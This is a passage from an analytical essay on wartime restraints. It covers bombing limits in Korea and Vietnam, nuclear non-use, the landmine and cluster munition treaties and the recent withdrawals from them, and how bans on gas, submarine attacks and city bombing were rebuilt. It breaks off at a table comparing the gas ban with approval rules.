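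China also sent troops. The historian Chen Jian, working from Chinese sources, puts the total at about 320,000 between 1965 and 1969, with a peak of 170,000 in 1967. The troops repaired roads and railways and manned anti-aircraft guns. The political scientist Allen Whiting argues that China let American intelligence see them so that Washington would take the warning seriously.

But China also limited what the troops did. HistoryNet reports that it kept them away from the demilitarised zone between North and South, where they might have met American soldiers. In another conversation published by the History and Public Policy Program, Zhou called them logistical forces rather than combat volunteers. He wanted a long war in the South that did not spread to the North or to China. American bombing had already spread the war to the North, but China and the United States both wanted to avoid fighting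 each other on the ground.

This reciprocity was between Washington and Beijing. North Vietnam, which the zones also protected, made no comparable concession in the South.

### How Washington applied the limits

Unlike the river in Korea, which was a simple line, the rules in Vietnam required constant decisions. Parks describes how a proposed target passed from commanders in the theatre through Pacific headquarters and the Joint Chiefs to McNamara's civilian staff and the State Department, and then to Johnson's Tuesday lunch. There, the president and a few advisers used a single sheet of paper on each target to grade its military value, the risk to aircrews, likely civilian deaths and the danger to foreigners. Johnson reviewed the average grades and picked the targets. The White House could also set the date, route, weapons and number of aircraft.

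President Johnson's national security adviser, Rostow, reported in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that advisers would accept attacks on nine barracks and depots but put off attacks on a steel plant, a cement plant and six power stations. They also wanted to delay attacking an ammunition depot near Haiphong because many civilians might die.

Commanders sometimes added restrictions of their own. The White House told them to avoid targets in populated areas, and according to Parks, they turned this instruction into a ban because they feared the consequences of an incident.

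The North Vietnamese could infer the limits set at the Tuesday lunch from where bombs fell. Parks describes how they put anti-aircraft missiles in or beside populated areas and stored fuel along the dikes. The inner zones around Hanoi and Haiphong protected missiles that could hit aircraft outside the zones. An enemy that sees a limit may therefore exploit it instead of adopting a similar one.

The limits on bombing North Vietnam also shifted during the war. In May 1967 the N.Z. Press Association's *Hanoi Bombing Believed Halted* repeated an American newspaper's report that Johnson had again barred bombers from Hanoi and Haiphong. In August he allowed raids on a railway within twelve miles of China, inside the buffer zone. That month Chinese fighters shot down two American aircraft that had strayed over the border, but China did not widen the war.

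### What Nixon relaxed in 1972

The United States carried out only limited strikes on North Vietnam between late 1968 and early 1972, and General John Lavelle lost his command because some of them were falsely reported. In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with a conventional army. President Richard Nixon resumed large-scale bombing and had the navy mine the North's ports, which Johnson had refused to do. In December, B-52s bombed targets close to Hanoi and Haiphong.

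Nixon had visited Beijing that February, and both China and the Soviet Union now wanted better relations with Washington. This reduced the danger that had made Johnson cautious, and neither country entered the war in response to the mining or bombing. Nixon still did not invade the North. Thompson notes that the bombers largely spared the two cities themselves. According to Parks, they also attacked guns on the dikes with weapons that would not breach the dikes.

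### Whether the limits prolonged the wars

American officers argued that the limits had caused deaths and possibly prevented victory. The *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, records that field commands believed Americans were dying because of the restrictions. Parks mainly blames the gradual increase in bombing, which gave North Vietnam time to build its air defences, import 2,000 generators and organise more than half a million civilians to repair roads and move supplies. He is certain that bombing to the limit of the law would have ended the war on favourable terms and at much lower cost.

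The restrictions clearly endangered aircrews, but they may not have decided the war. Clodfelter estimates that in 1967 communist forces in the South needed only about 34 tons of supplies a day from outside. A small convoy could carry that much, so even heavy bombing of the North could hardly have cut off those supplies. A declassified CIA paper forecast that attacking transport in the Chinese buffer zone would reduce imports only slightly and briefly. In 1972 the invading army needed far more fuel and ammunition, which made bombing more effective. Thompson calls the effect of that year's bombing dramatic but temporary.

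When Washington lifted a restriction, the results often disappointed the people who had asked for it. The raids on the Yalu bridges did not stop the Chinese, and by the time American aircraft attacked North Vietnam's oil depots in 1966, the North had dispersed much of its fuel in barrels. Parks can fairly answer that this dispersal proves his point about delay. Korea is harder for him to explain, because American bombers destroyed most of North Korea's cities and the war still ended in a stalemate, although it is an imperfect test because Manchuria remained off limits to American bombers throughout.

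The objection also depends on what China would have done. *Washington Deterred* argues that China was unlikely to intervene in Vietnam and would probably not have changed the outcome if it had. Qiang Zhai, another historian who has used Chinese records, believes that an invasion of the North would have created a real danger of war between China and the United States. The evidence favours Zhai on the danger, given the troops China had already sent, but it cannot settle what a Chinese army would have achieved.

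### Why neither war became nuclear

Neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had nuclear weapons, so the United States could have used its own against either one without fearing retaliation in kind from that country. In November 1950 Truman told reporters that using the bomb was under active consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. In April 1951 Truman sent bombers and nuclear weapons to the Pacific. In May 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower's advisers approved plans that included nuclear attacks on China if the Korean War expanded.

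Eisenhower later claimed that nuclear threats had produced the armistice. Foot doubts this, because China made its main concession on prisoners of war in March, weeks after Stalin's death and before the American warnings of May.

Political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons developed during these years. Her best evidence from Korea is that Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, complained about the "tabu" on atomic weapons and wanted to destroy it, which they would hardly have done if it had not restricted them. By the time of Vietnam, she thinks, the taboo was strong enough that leaders seldom considered nuclear weapons seriously.

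Critics point to more practical reasons. In 1950 the American stockpile was small and the air force wanted it for a possible war with the Soviet Union, which had tested its own bomb the year before. Korea offered few suitable targets, and an unsuccessful nuclear attack would have made the weapon less frightening elsewhere. Scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam would bring little military benefit and might lead to nuclear attacks on American bases. T. V. Paul, another political scientist, prefers to call non-use a tradition, upheld largely by concern for reputation. Survey experiments by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that many Americans would support a nuclear strike if it worked better than a conventional one.

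Records from the Vietnam War show both strategic and moral reasons for not using nuclear weapons. In early 1968 General William Westmoreland, the American commander, began planning for their use in case the base at Khe Sanh was about to fall. President Johnson feared a wider war and stopped the planning when he learned of it. In April 1972 the White House taping system recorded Nixon suggesting to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that they use a nuclear bomb. Kissinger replied that it would be too much. Nixon had few moral objections himself, but he knew that other people did, and he would have had to deal with their reaction as well as the Soviet and Chinese response.

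## Landmines and cluster munitions, where the rival was not bound

In the 1990s, campaigners set out to create a horror of anti-personnel mines similar to the horror of nuclear weapons, though mines were a much more ordinary weapon. The treaty they won requires its members to give up these mines whatever their enemies do. Russia never joined it or the later ban on cluster munitions, so for years several of its neighbours observed a limit that their most likely enemy did not accept.

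### What the two conventions forbid

Members of the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 United Nations treaty on anti-personnel mines, undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, keep or transfer such mines, or to help anyone else do so. The ban covers mines designed to explode when a person touches or comes near them, but not mines set off by vehicles, even if those also explode when somebody tampers with them. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear land.

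The United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) follows the same pattern. A cluster munition scatters smaller explosives, each weighing less than 20 kilograms, and those that fail to explode lie on the ground much like mines. The convention exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one is heavy enough, seeks out a single target, and has both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation features. Members have eight years to destroy their stocks.

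Unlike the Geneva Protocol, both treaties forbid reservations, and because members must destroy the weapon, they also lose the means to retaliate in kind.

Leaving out reciprocity made sense. The victims of mines are mostly civilians, often in the country that laid them and long after the war has ended. A state that gives up mines therefore spares some of its own people even if its enemy keeps using them. A ban that applied only between members would also have achieved very little. Earlier negotiations at the United Nations had needed every state's consent, and the heaviest users of mines would not give it. Any country with a rival outside the treaty could then have kept its mines.

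However, a member fighting an army that uses mines has to do without a weapon its enemy has. Fear of retaliation in kind gives it no reason to accept this, since an enemy that already lays mines will keep laying them whatever the member does. In the repeated game, R − P is zero, so the ban needed some other support.

### How the bans held in peacetime

Much of that support came from campaigning. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article, describes how he worked with campaign groups and a coalition of small and middle powers, and deliberately bypassed the United Nations talks. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize two months before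 122 countries signed the treaty. By 2026, 94 countries had finished destroying their stocks, which totaled more than 55 million mines.

Global Rift also credits the treaty with making mines shameful, so that for years even the major powers outside it largely avoided using them. The effect of shame is hard to test, because a country that isn't using mines may have no need for them. But the treaty had to rely largely on shame, since its formal enforcement is weak. Members report every year on their stocks and can send up to nine experts to investigate a suspected breach, but after that they can only recommend measures.

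The bans were easier to keep because members could give up these weapons and still rely on an ally that had not. Many members belong to NATO, whose strongest power, the United States, stayed outside both treaties. The cluster convention allows its members to fight beside forces that use cluster munitions, as long as they do not use the weapons themselves or request their use when the choice of munitions is theirs alone. Canadian law, as published by the Department of Justice Canada, similarly allows operations with a non-member that lays mines, as long as Canada does not actively assist in laying them.

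Most members also saw little need for mines. When Ukraine signed the convention in 1999, it had the fifth largest stock in the world, according to Babel's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the convention*. In 2025 its foreign ministry said that the circumstances of the present war "did not exist and could not have been foreseen" when Ukraine joined, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports. The ministry had a legal motive to say this, but a government that expected a long land war would probably have been slower to give up so many mines. Wallace similarly found that countries with recent experience of war took longer to ratify the Geneva Conventions.

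### The withdrawals

The first departure came more than two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the cluster convention, and the Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions* reports when the withdrawal took effect. The dates for withdrawals from the mine convention come from a survey by the Russian news outlet RBC, *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам* (2026).

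| Withdrawal took effect | State | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2025 | Lithuania | Cluster munitions |
| 27 December 2025 | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Anti-personnel mines |
| 10 January 2026 | Finland | Anti-personnel mines |
| 20 February 2026 | Poland | Anti-personnel mines |

Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland do not appear under cluster munitions because they had never joined that convention.

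Lithuania justified its withdrawal by arguing that it needed every means of deterring an aggressor and that Russia was using cluster munitions itself, according to NV's *Vilnius exits cluster munitions treaty, citing Russian threat* (2025). It promised to collect unexploded munitions as soon as possible after any fighting. Its defence minister, Dovilė Šakalienė, called the decision a "strategic message that we are prepared to use absolutely everything", in an agency report carried by Space War. Lithuania wanted Russia to notice the withdrawal, because it might help to deter an attack even before the army had bought any of the weapons. Germany, by contrast, had hidden its breaches at sea in 1939.

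Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that his country faced no immediate military threat. But it has a long border with Russia, which is not a party to the mine treaty, and Finns had seen how Russia fights. He promised that Finland would not use mines in peacetime. According to RBC, Poland and the Baltic states gave much the same reasons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2025) said it deeply regretted Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions convention and thought the move weakened vital protections for civilians. It added that no state had renounced a global humanitarian treaty before. Carlos Sorreta, the Philippine ambassador who presided over the convention's meetings, accepted in his *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania's effective withdrawal* that Lithuania had a sovereign right to leave, and hoped no other state would follow. The mine treaty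 then lost five members within two months, which the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, objected to the withdrawals from the mine ban treaty. He said such treaties exist mainly to govern conduct in war, so following them in peacetime but abandoning them in war, or when new security concerns arise, seriously undermines them. He also thought the long-term danger to civilians far outweighed any military advantage.

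Some campaigners go further and deny that mines give any military advantage. Humanity & Inclusion's *Ukraine announces departure from Ottawa Treaty* cites "many reports" that anti-personnel mines no longer work in modern warfare. Finnish officials drew the opposite lesson from Ukraine, where both armies have fought among minefields. If the campaigners were right, a state would lose nothing by giving up mines, and doing so would hardly count as restraint, but the governments that left the treaty clearly believed that giving them up put them at a disadvantage.

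### Ukraine's suspension and the wartime clause

A member can leave either convention six months after giving notice and fully explaining its reasons. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. This clause applies equally to an aggressor and its victim. It did not delay the five states that left the mine treaty, because they were at peace, but it did apply to Ukraine.

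President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025. Parliament then voted instead to suspend the convention until Russia's aggression had completely stopped, probably because the clause would have made an ordinary withdrawal useless. The one-sentence notice, which the United Nations (2025) circulated under the title *Ukraine*, suspends the convention from 17 July 2025 "in accordance with" the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties begin and end.

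Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental change of circumstances. It also argued that Russia's mass use of mines gave the aggressor an asymmetric advantage and restricted Ukraine's right of self-defence under the UN Charter.

Lawyers have raised several objections to Ukraine's suspension of the treaty. *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict. Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention* points to the words "never under any circumstances", which the negotiators deliberately left without exceptions. Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* explains that Ukraine could not rely on Russia's conduct either, because Russia never joined the treaty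 and so cannot have breached it. Even if Russia had been a member, the law of treaties would exclude that argument.

The wartime clause is also evidence against Ukraine's claim that it could not have foreseen its situation. The negotiators expected a member at war might want to leave, and they wrote a rule to prevent that. The rule would be pointless if a member could suspend the treaty instead.

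The legal case against Ukraine is therefore strong, but the complaint about fairness remains, because the clause holds a victim of invasion to a limit that the invader never accepted. Several members, including Norway, Switzerland and Austria, sent the UN formal objections, and none of those three was fighting a war of this kind. In December 2025 the members' annual meeting rejected the suspension and reaffirmed that the treaty applies during armed conflict, according to *States Parties Affirm* by Norwegian People's Aid. Civil society groups had warned that accepting the suspension could weaken respect for every treaty on the conduct of war (*Joint statement on Ukraine's suspension of Mine Ban Treaty*, Handicap International, 2025).

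These objections did not stop Ukraine. In October 2025, the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) reported no information that Ukraine was actually using the mines. A year later Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual report, found that Ukraine was using and producing them, including mines that it made on 3D printers or dropped from drones. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) quotes this finding. Ukraine's supporters objected to the suspension but kept paying to clear its land, and the same article reports that Ukraine received 28 per cent of the world's funding for mine action in 2025.

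### What the departing states have made and laid

None of the five countries that left the treaty appears on Landmine Monitor's 2026 list of countries where governments had recently used anti-personnel mines. But Poland, one of the five, intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and production could begin "as early as the end of 2026", according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Those 15 million mines would equal more than a quarter of all the mines that members have destroyed since the treaty began. Polish officials have talked of laying them along the country's borders and exporting some to allies.

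Finland's plans have slipped or changed. In January 2026, its armed forces hoped to have the first new mines in 2027, according to Gamereactor's *Finland to acquire landmines and begin military training after treaty exit* (2026). By November, the plan was to start producing one million mines in 2028. The army's inspector of engineers said it would use them only in emergency conditions. Lithuania plans to spend hundreds of millions of euros on buying and making munitions, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026).

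Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, but the withdrawals did not cause the increase. The National attributes it mainly to newly laid mines in Myanmar and to refugees returning to Syria, and neither country has joined the treaty. Any civilian casualties the withdrawals cause will come later, wherever the five countries lay their mines.

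### A general failure or a regional exception

These events may show that a one-sided restraint lasts only until the threat comes close. The five governments kept the ban on mines while war with Russia seemed remote, and dropped it when the invasion of Ukraine changed their minds. The withdrawals can also be read as a regional exception to a treaty that largely held. Tamar Gabelnick, the director of the campaign, takes this view and says the withdrawals "do not define the treaty".

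The membership figures seem to support her, but they are consistent with both readings. The Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) counted 166 members before the withdrawals, and with five departures and one new member there are now 162. The ICRC's *Reneging on cluster munitions ban endangers civilian lives and erodes IHL* counts more than 110 states still in the cluster convention. Most of these countries have no powerful neighbour fighting a major land war with mines, so their continued membership shows only that the ban is easy to keep without such a threat.

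A better test compares only states under similar pressure. Six NATO members that belonged to the mine treaty have a land border with Russia, and five of them left. Only Norway stayed, and it also objected to Ukraine's suspension. Norway's reputation was more closely tied to these bans than most countries' were, since negotiators adopted the mine treaty in Oslo and governments signed the cluster convention there. Its border with Russia is also short and lies in the far north, so mines may be less useful to it than to Finland or Poland. One case isn't enough to separate these explanations, but it shows that a state with a threatening neighbour doesn't always withdraw.

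Lebanon is the other main exception. It joined the mine treaty in May 2026, although its neighbours Syria and Israel are outside it. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) holds Lebanon up as an example to other states because it joined "in the midst of a crisis". Its accession is evidence against the idea that states accept such limits only when they feel safe. But it is unclear whether Lebanon's army had any plans to use mines, and if it had none, the country gave up little by joining.

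The stigma also seems to have weakened outside Europe. In 2025, the Trump administration reversed earlier American limits on landmines. According to Common Dreams, Landmine Monitor cites visual evidence that American forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. This would not breach the treaty, which the United States never joined and which does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

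The wartime clause may have hastened the departures. A government that thinks it might need mines in a future war has to leave while still at peace, because once the fighting starts it is too late. Ukraine's difficulty showed this in the same months that its neighbours were giving notice of withdrawal. Although the clause makes the ban firmer for members that go to war, it also gives nervous members a reason to leave before they know whether they will need mines.

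## How restraints were rebuilt after wars

The five countries that left the mine treaty could rejoin it if the threat from Russia faded. Governments have restored restraints after worse failures. The table shows how long they took to agree on a new text after each collapse or serious breach.

| Limit | Collapse or breach | New text | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 1915, at Ypres | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | 10 years |
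| Submarines | 1917, German campaign | Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty, 1930 | 13 years |
| Gas | 1935, in Ethiopia | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 58 years |
| Submarines | 1939, German campaign | San Remo Manual, 1994 (not a treaty) | 55 years |
| Bombing of cities | 1940, Britain and Germany | Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, 1977 | 37 years |

### The submarine rule, written again

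In February 1922 the five main naval powers signed a treaty in Washington that would have restricted submarines and banned gas. Its submarine rules were much stricter than the ones Germany had abandoned in 1917. The five agreed not to use submarines against each other's merchant trade at all. A captain who broke the prize rules could be tried as if for piracy, even if he had followed orders. France did not ratify the treaty, so it never took effect.

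The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 succeeded by requiring less of states. Article 22 only restated the prize rules for submarines and left out the criminal penalties. Most of the treaty set limits on the number and size of warships, which expired at the end of 1936. By then the powers could no longer agree on such limits. Japan had walked out of the conference on a new treaty in January 1936, and Italy had refused to sign the result. Yet both signed the protocol that kept the submarine rule in force, and 48 states had accepted it by the outbreak of war.

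Japan accepted the rule restricting submarine attacks on merchant ships but refused a limit on battleships, which suggests that the submarine rule demanded little of it. A battleship limit would have restrained its navy at once, whereas the submarine rule required nothing until a war began. The rule also didn't fix what had made the old one fail, and Britain, which had the most to gain from it, had no new way to make an enemy obey. In 1939 the restored rule restrained Germany for only a few weeks.

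### The judgment on Dönitz

After the war the victors could have strengthened the rule by punishing those who broke it. According to the Robert H. Jackson Center, Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, offered Admiral Nimitz's written answers in evidence on 2 July 1946. He argued that if the American navy had fought in the same way, the German practice could not have been criminal. Two weeks later, in a speech that Harvard Law School has published, he added that the 1930 treaty had dropped the penalties proposed in 1922. He thought it unjust to hold soldiers criminally responsible for legal questions that international conferences had failed to settle.

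On 1 October, the judges declined to convict Dönitz for attacking armed British merchant ships. They found that he had broken the 1936 Protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning in declared zones and by ordering captains not to rescue survivors. But they cited the British order for the Skagerrak and Nimitz's answers as reasons to leave these breaches out of his sentence, and gave him ten years in prison for his other crimes.

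The rule therefore survived as law, but the most prominent man to break it received no punishment for it. Courts did punish the killing of survivors. In 1945 a British court in Hamburg sentenced a U-boat captain, Heinz-Wilhelm Eck, to death after his crew fired on survivors of a Greek steamer they had sunk. Neither Britain nor the United States claimed a right to kill survivors, so punishing Eck did not call their own policy into question.

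The three American naval officers who attended Dönitz's trial objected to prosecuting military men at all. In the Navy Department Library version of their report, they call it an "anomaly" and say that no soldier had ever answered to an international tribunal for what he did in battle. Their own navy had fought the same kind of campaign, which gave them a reason to dislike the precedent.

### Three decades without a rule on bombing

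The Allies had bombed more cities than anyone else, and after the war they largely avoided the subject of bombing. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted nobody for the air raids on Warsaw, Rotterdam or London. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 protected hospitals and civilians in enemy hands but set no general limit on bombing. In 1956 the Red Cross drafted rules that would have restricted it, including a ban on weapons whose effects the attacker could not control. The ban could have applied to nuclear weapons, and governments let the draft lapse.

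Governments adopted Additional Protocol I in June 1977. By then the negotiations included many former colonies, few of which had bomber fleets to protect from restrictions. The Protocol defines a military objective as something that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. An attacker may not treat several separate objectives in a city as a single target, which rules out area bombing. It also may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The Protocol provides for a fact-finding commission similar to the one Mander proposed in 1939, but the commission can investigate only with the consent of the states involved.

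The Protocol forbids reprisals against civilians, but when Britain ratified it in 1998, it claimed the right to respond to an enemy's serious and deliberate attacks on civilians with otherwise forbidden measures in order to stop them. Britain and the United States also said that the new rules did not cover nuclear weapons, and the United States never ratified the Protocol. The naval powers kept attacks on merchant ships largely outside the Protocol by limiting the rules to warfare that affects civilians on land.

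### From a promise about gas to inspections

The Geneva Protocol survived the Second World War, but governments still disagreed about what it covered. In Vietnam, American troops used large amounts of CS, a tear gas, to drive enemy soldiers out of tunnels and bunkers. The United States argued that the Protocol did not apply to tear gas. When the United States ratified the Protocol in 1975, it gave up the first use of such agents in war, with some exceptions.

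Negotiators in Geneva spent the 1980s on a treaty that would abolish chemical weapons. The main obstacle was inspection. The Soviet Union had long resisted it, but in 1987 accepted inspections at short notice on its territory. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised that once the treaty took effect, the United States would not use chemical weapons, even in retaliation. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it came into force in 1997.

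The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, and it allows no reservations to its main articles. Members must declare their stocks, destroy them under inspection and open parts of their chemical industry to inspectors. Like the mine treaty, the convention therefore takes away the means of retaliating in kind, but Russia and the United States both joined this one, so each could watch the other destroy its weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, has 193 member states. According to OPCW (2025), by 2023 it had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared.

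### What brings a limit back

Revulsion helped produce all these texts, but the victors' interests explain more of their timing. After 1918 Britain wanted limits on submarines because they had nearly cut off its imports. After 1945 Britain and the United States were building nuclear forces to threaten cities, which gave them a reason to resist limits on bombing. A treaty on bombing came only in 1977, 32 years after people had seen burned cities.

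Revulsion and the interests of the last war's victors do not necessarily change what a state would gain by breaking the limit in the next war. In the repeated game, that gain is T − R, and it shrinks if the weapon loses value. Gas became less valuable to the United States and the Soviet Union once they had nuclear weapons, which made gas easier to give up.

The gain from breaking a limit also shrinks when obeying it becomes easier. In 1972 American laser-guided bombs brought down the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which had survived years of raids with ordinary bombs. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the bombs American aircraft dropped in the Gulf War of 1991, but about two thirds in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. An air force that can hit a factory has less reason to burn the district around it. These weapons became common well after 1977, so they explain later conduct better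 than they explain that year's treaty.

Verification raises q by making violations easier to notice, but governments still have to decide whether to respond. The submarine rule of 1930 unsurprisingly restored little restraint, because submarines were still as valuable as weapons, complying was no easier, and there was no verification.

### Merchant ships after 1945

The next major campaign against merchant ships came in the Iran-Iraq War, which began in 1980. From 1984 Iraqi aircraft regularly fired missiles at tankers carrying Iranian oil, many of them neutral. A pilot has even less chance than a submarine captain of searching a ship or getting its crew to safety. Iraq exported its oil by pipeline, so Iran had no Iraqi tankers to attack in return. Iran instead attacked neutral ships trading with Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which were supporting Iraq.

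Neutral states mostly punished Iran for attacks on shipping. In 1987 the United States put Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag and escorted them, and its navy fought Iranian forces. It took no such action against Iraq, even after an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark that May and killed 37 sailors. Neutrals can punish violations at sea, but in this war Washington feared an Iranian victory more than it objected to Iraqi attacks on shipping.

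Legal and naval experts, acting in a personal capacity, spent six years restating the law in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994). The manual applies the same rules to submarines, surface ships and aircraft. Under the manual, a state cannot escape its duties by declaring a zone, as Germany tried to do in 1939. It also exempts passenger ships from attack while they carry only civilians.

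For other enemy merchant ships, the Manual accepts much of what German lawyers argued at Nuremberg. These ships may become lawful targets if they sail in an enemy convoy, help enemy intelligence, carry military materials or have guns that could damage a warship. Neutral ships keep more protection and may not be attacked merely for carrying guns. Doswald-Beck (1995), the published explanation of the rules, adds that an enemy merchant ship that is not a military objective may still be captured.

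The experts had thus brought the rule closer to what navies had done, so it is easier to keep but protects fewer ships. States also interpret it differently. The American military manual treats an enemy merchant ship that persistently refuses to stop as a military objective, whereas under the British manual this depends on the circumstances.

The Manual has not prevented attacks on trade. From November 2023 the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea, many with no evident military role, and sank several. The Houthis have no merchant fleet, so nobody could retaliate in kind. Restraints at sea have been rebuilt mainly in written rules, but these have not been properly tested, because no two major navies have fought a long war over trade since 1945.

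### Gas against Iran, in Syria and in Ukraine

United Nations investigators confirmed in March 1984 that Iraq had used mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun against Iran. Iraq kept using gas, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of people in a gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. The Security Council condemned the use of gas but did not punish Iraq. The investigators' findings made little difference because the major powers did not want Iraq to lose. Iran, like Ethiopia and China before it, had little means of retaliating with gas.

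Syria was a test of the stronger Chemical Weapons Convention. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. To avoid American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But attacks continued, many of them with chlorine, which no treaty could abolish because industry needs it. Sarin killed more people in 2017, so Syria had either hidden some of its stock or made more. The United States responded with air strikes on the Syrian military in 2017 and 2018 (Orchard and Wiener, *Norms and Norm Contestation*, 2023). Syria had given up most of its weapons under verification, but only force imposed a serious penalty for using them, and only after some attacks.

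The dispute in Ukraine concerns CS, a tear gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its use as a method of warfare but lets police forces keep it, so it remained available after countries destroyed their chemical weapons stocks. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* cites Western intelligence findings that Russian forces use a riot-control agent to drive soldiers out of trenches and then shoot them. American troops used CS in much the same way in Vietnam.

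The OPCW confirmed the tear gas CS near the front line in Ukraine in reports of November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025. For the second report, two laboratories separately tested nine samples from three incidents and found CS or related compounds in all the grenades. The samples for the third report included the remains of a drone, according to The Sun's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*.

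None of the three reports named the army responsible. OPCW staff said their mandate was "never to look at where the grenades came from" (*OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, Arms Control Today). Ukraine therefore carried out its own investigation with OPCW help, which concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a CS grenade on Ukrainian troops in September 2024 (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). The evidence included a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. The findings came out in November 2026, two years after the first laboratory confirmation.

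The scale of use is much less certain than the presence of CS. In March 2026 Ukraine (2026) counted more than 12,500 incidents involving hazardous chemical munitions, and by November its count had reached 14,000. Soldiers needed medical care in 3,000 of them. These are Ukraine's own figures, and the OPCW has examined only a handful of cases. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them, while Ukraine says its forces do not use riot-control agents in the war. After the first OPCW report, the Russian Foreign Ministry called the way the evidence was collected "highly questionable", according to TASS's *OPCW technical secretariat involved in Kiev’s chemical provocation against Russia* (2024).

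On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using chemical weapons and asked for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. A week earlier, the EU had warned that the ban might lose credibility without accountability (Interfax-Ukraine's *EU calls on Russia to stop using chemical weapons against Ukrainians*). The EU also offered further sanctions, so outsiders can still punish a breach, though slowly.

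Orchard and Wiener distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is worth having. Russia disputes the facts but does not defend gas as a weapon, which suggests that the stigma still has some influence. None of the three OPCW reports found nerve agents or mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention appears to have restored restraint in the use of those agents between the powers that destroyed their stocks, but not in the use of cheap chemicals that states may lawfully keep.

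### Cities and power systems

After the Korean War, American air forces no longer set out to burn whole cities. This restraint returned even though the United States never ratified Additional Protocol I, so the treaty can hardly be the main reason. More accurate bombing and more limited war goals are more likely causes.

Accurate weapons also made it easier to attack power systems, which serve both armies and hospitals. American aircraft disabled much of Iraq's electricity supply in 1991, and water pumps and sewage plants stopped working. The Hague draft did not settle whether such systems may be attacked, and neither does the Protocol's definition of a military objective. Accuracy also does not guarantee that a city will survive. By 2025, United Nations satellite surveys showed damage to most buildings in Gaza. Israel, which has not joined the Protocol, blamed Hamas for fighting from among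 civilians.

Russia is a party to the Protocol, but in 2019 it withdrew its general consent to the fact-finding commission. Since October 2022 it has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's power stations and substations with missiles and drones. It says these targets support the Ukrainian military. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over the attacks of the first winter. Its judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive. Precision weapons did little to protect Ukrainians from these attacks because the grid itself was the target.

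Ukraine has attacked Russian oil refineries and some power facilities in return. In March 2025 the two governments agreed, with American mediation, to stop attacking energy facilities for thirty days. Each soon accused the other of breaking the agreement, and it lapsed in April. Russian attacks on Ukraine's grid continued into 2026.

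## Why approval rules inside one state lack reciprocity

During the energy truce of March 2025, Russia and Ukraine could see when a missile hit a power station, but neither could see how many people on the other side had approved the launch. A rival therefore has little chance of enforcing an approval rule. The table compares the ban on poison gas, which fear of retaliation did much to uphold, with a rule that three people must approve a missile strike.

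| | Ban on gas | Rule that three people must approve a strike |
|---|---|---|
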